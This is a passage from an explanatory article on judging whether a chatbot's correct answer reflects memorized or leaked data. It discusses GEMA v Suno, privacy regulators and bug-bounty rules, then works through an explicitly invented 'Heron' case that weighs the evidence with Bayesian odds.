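In July 2026 the same chamber ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose AI generates music. This time the dispute was over the music of six songs. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that GEMA used between four and 176 prompts per song, each giving only the original lyrics, the title and a musical style. GEMA then documented the outputs that were most like the originals, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*.

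The court reasoned correctly that repeating a prompt doesn't steer a model, because neither the prompt nor the weights change. But choosing the best of 176 outputs affects what a match proves. If luck would produce a fair resemblance once in 100 attempts, 176 attempts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one. If the resemblance was so close that luck would produce it once in a billion attempts, the repetition would hardly matter. The court ruled out chance because the matches were long and complex, which puts them closer to the one-in-a-billion case.

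GEMA did lose its claim that the works had been made available to the public because of the repetition. Under German law, that means people can get a work at a time of their choosing, and the court was not satisfied that they could if it might take 176 attempts. The same outputs were still enough to prove memorization. The Suno judgment isn't final either.

### Other institutions, other questions

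American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper think that, under current law, courts will most likely hold that a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work without much difficulty, a result they find unsatisfying. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American cases, as the paper discloses. A British court has held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

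A test based on easy extraction could miss the kind of information people worry about. Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data. The model did not reproduce the book, but its continuation gave the hero's name, James Stark, and called him Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. It could have learned both names from reviews. Still, a model can evidently give correct names from a text that nobody manages to extract, and that is enough to harm someone whose secret is a name.

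Privacy regulators look at the risk to everyone in the training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it is insignificant, whether someone tries to extract the data or just asks the model questions. The assessment has to allow for all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The company has to document its case, so the burden of proof is not on the person whose data may be in the model.

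This division of labour is sensible because only the company can inspect the training data. But a model could fail the regulators' test without containing anything about Ines Halloran, so a finding that it isn't anonymous wouldn't explain how it produced her birthday. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about his invented murder conviction doesn't depend on where the falsehood came from, because it relies on the rule that personal data must be accurate.

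Companies that pay outsiders to report security flaws have to distinguish real leaks from text the model made up. When OpenAI opened its bug-bounty programme in 2023, its rules excluded cases in which a user gets the model to pretend to reveal secrets. Google's criteria from the same year covered the extraction of training data only if the data was sensitive and not public. Under rules like these, a screenshot of a chatbot appearing to reveal a secret earns no reward, and neither does a genuine extraction if the text is on a public webpage. Companies revise their rules, so anyone planning to submit a report should check the current version first.

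### An order of checks

An ordinary user has no court to compel disclosure but can collect evidence in a sensible order. Checks that preserve evidence come first, because later ones can destroy it. For example, asking the chatbot again may change its saved notes, and posting publicly creates new pages that a search will then find.

1. Save the whole conversation, including any wrong answers before the right one. Record the date, the product and model, the type of account, and whether web search and memory were on.
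2. Write down the exact claim before testing it. Decide which answers will count as a match and how many times to ask.
3. Confirm that the claim is true with someone who is entitled to know, and don't tell the chatbot the result.
4. Inspect the context: earlier messages, saved notes, uploaded files, connected folders and any searches the product ran.
5. Search for a public source, and note the date, the queries and the places searched.
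6. Ask the original question again in fresh conversations, using an account with no history and with web search off.
7. Ask matched control questions, to which the same answer could only be a guess.
8. Search open collections of training text.
9. Ask the company for its records.

If the claim turns out to be false, or the answer is in an uploaded file, there is no need to continue.

The last step can take a long time. EU law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. This should cover a user's own conversations and saved notes, but a search of the training data is much harder to obtain. Complaints to regulators take even longer. Holmen's complaint was still pending more than a year and a half after noyb filed it.

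### A project called Heron

The following case is invented. Dana Whitlock works for Wexcombe Pumps, which is secretly developing a pump under the name Heron. She asks a chatbot what the company is working on, and the reply mentions "a project called Heron". She believes somebody has leaked the plans.

Whitlock saves the conversation and decides that only "Heron" as the name of a project or product will count as a match. She already knows the name is right. Her work account can search the company's shared drive, which would be the simplest explanation, but the log shows the chatbot opened no files. She finds nothing in her saved notes or old conversations either.

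Three explanations remain: the chatbot guessed the name, learned it from a public page, or learned it from a private document. Suppose the odds of these before the test are 100 to 4 to 1. These figures are also invented, but stating them lets a colleague dispute them and redo the calculation.

She then has someone ask the original question in 100 fresh conversations on a clean account, and ask the same question once about each of 100 fictional pump makers. A heron is a water bird, and the ancient engineer Hero of Alexandria, also called Heron, described a water pump. A model may therefore be more likely to produce the name "Heron" for any pump company, even if it has no information about Wexcombe. Asking about fictional banks would not reveal this tendency.

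Suppose "Heron" comes up in 3 of the 100 conversations about Wexcombe and 2 of the 100 about fictional companies. The ratio is 1.5, but a difference of one answer could easily be luck. Taken at face value, the ratio changes the odds from 100 : 4 : 1 to 100 : 6 : 1.5, which makes the probability of a guess 93%.

If the name instead comes up in 60 conversations about Wexcombe and 2 about fictional companies, the likelihood ratio for one answer of "Heron" is 30. This assumes that a chatbot with a source gives the name 60% of the time and one without a source gives it 2% of the time. The ratio counts only once, however often the chatbot gives the name, because a model can keep repeating a name it invented.

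The odds are now 100 : 120 : 30, so there is a 60% probability that there was some source, and Whitlock should look for it. She checks trademark filings, job advertisements, conference programmes and open training collections. Suppose this search would find four out of five public pages that could have been the source, but it finds none. The odds for a public page then fall to a fifth, from 120 to 24.

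| Explanation | Before the test | 3 against 2 | 60 against 2 | 60 against 2, then a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 95% | 93% | 40% | 65% |
| Public page | 4% | 6% | 48% | 16% |
| Private document | 1% | 1% | 12% | 19% |

The failed search makes a private document more likely, as Whitlock would expect, but it also makes a guess more likely. A guess is once again the leading explanation, even though the chatbot gave the right name 60 times out of 100.

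### Grading the two verdicts

With 3 against 2, the chatbot probably guessed, and the test found no sign of a source. The private document could still be the source, since a model may have memorized a text and seldom reproduce it.

Whitlock should also repeat the question in her work account. If "Heron" comes up 80 times out of 100 there and only 3 times in the clean account, the name came from something in the work account that she missed, such as a saved note or a file. Testing only in the clean account can't show this, because the source isn't there. The verdict would also change if the original answer contained other correct details that only insiders knew, such as the pump's budget and launch date.

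With 60 against 2 and a failed search, the right verdict is "unresolved". A one in five chance that a document was exposed is still serious enough for the company to act on. It can check who has had access to the Heron files, find out whether anyone has pasted them into a chatbot, and ask the chatbot's operator to investigate.

The verdict depends heavily on the two matches among the fictional companies. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of such matches could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, the ratio could be as low as about 7, and a guess would have been the most likely explanation, at 74%, even before the search. Asking about 1,000 fictional companies would narrow that range.

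Whitlock could also test how often the chatbot repeats the same name for a company that doesn't exist, by asking about 50 such companies ten times each. If it gives the same name most of the time for only one company in ten, such stable guesses are unusual, and the ratio could be up to ten times higher. With a ratio of 300, the probabilities after the failed search would be 47% for a private document, 38% for a public page and 16% for a guess. The verdict would then be that the chatbot probably had a source, which may well be private.

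The evidence could also turn out to be weak. Suppose Wexcombe's existing pumps are called Egret and Bittern. Both are wading birds of the heron family, so Heron is an obvious name for the next one. None of the fictional companies had pumps with such names, so the controls couldn't detect this kind of guess. Whitlock should describe a fictional company that sells an Egret and a Bittern, and ask what it is working on. If the chatbot answers "Heron" in 55 of 100 conversations, the ratio falls from 30 to about 1.1, and the verdict becomes recombination, because the company itself had published the clues.

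A trademark filing for Heron, dated before the chatbot's answer, would make a public source the best explanation. The operator's logs could settle the matter if they showed that the chatbot had been given a file containing the name. If the operator searched its training data and found an internal Wexcombe document, that would be strong evidence of a leak, and the company would have to find out how the document got there.

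### Testing without spreading the secret

A careless investigation can do more damage than the original answer. If Whitlock asks 100 times whether Wexcombe has a project called Heron, she gives the operator the name 100 times, and the operator may train on those conversations. She should repeat the original question word for word, switch off any setting that allows training on her conversations, and count the matches on her own computer.

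Web searches leave records too. Anyone who searches for "Wexcombe" and "Heron" together reveals to the search company that the two are connected. It is safer to search for "Wexcombe" alone, or list all its trademark filings, and then look for "Heron" in the results. This finds less than an exact search, so the miss rate goes up. The person a private phone number belongs to should decide whether to search for the number itself. Nobody should ring an unknown number to find out whose it is, since calls from strangers harmed the Spanish engineer.

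Whitlock may later need to prove that she fixed the claim before testing it. She can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes completely if any part of the text changes. She sends the code to a colleague or posts it with a date, and reveals the text only if someone disputes her account. She should add a long random string to the text before calculating the code. Otherwise, anyone could run every word in a dictionary through the same software and find "Heron" almost immediately.

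She should report the case privately to her company's security staff and the chatbot's operator, and shouldn't post the screenshot. A public post would make the secret public, and the next model may learn it from that post. If she wants to ask other users about their experience, she can describe the case with a different company and bird.
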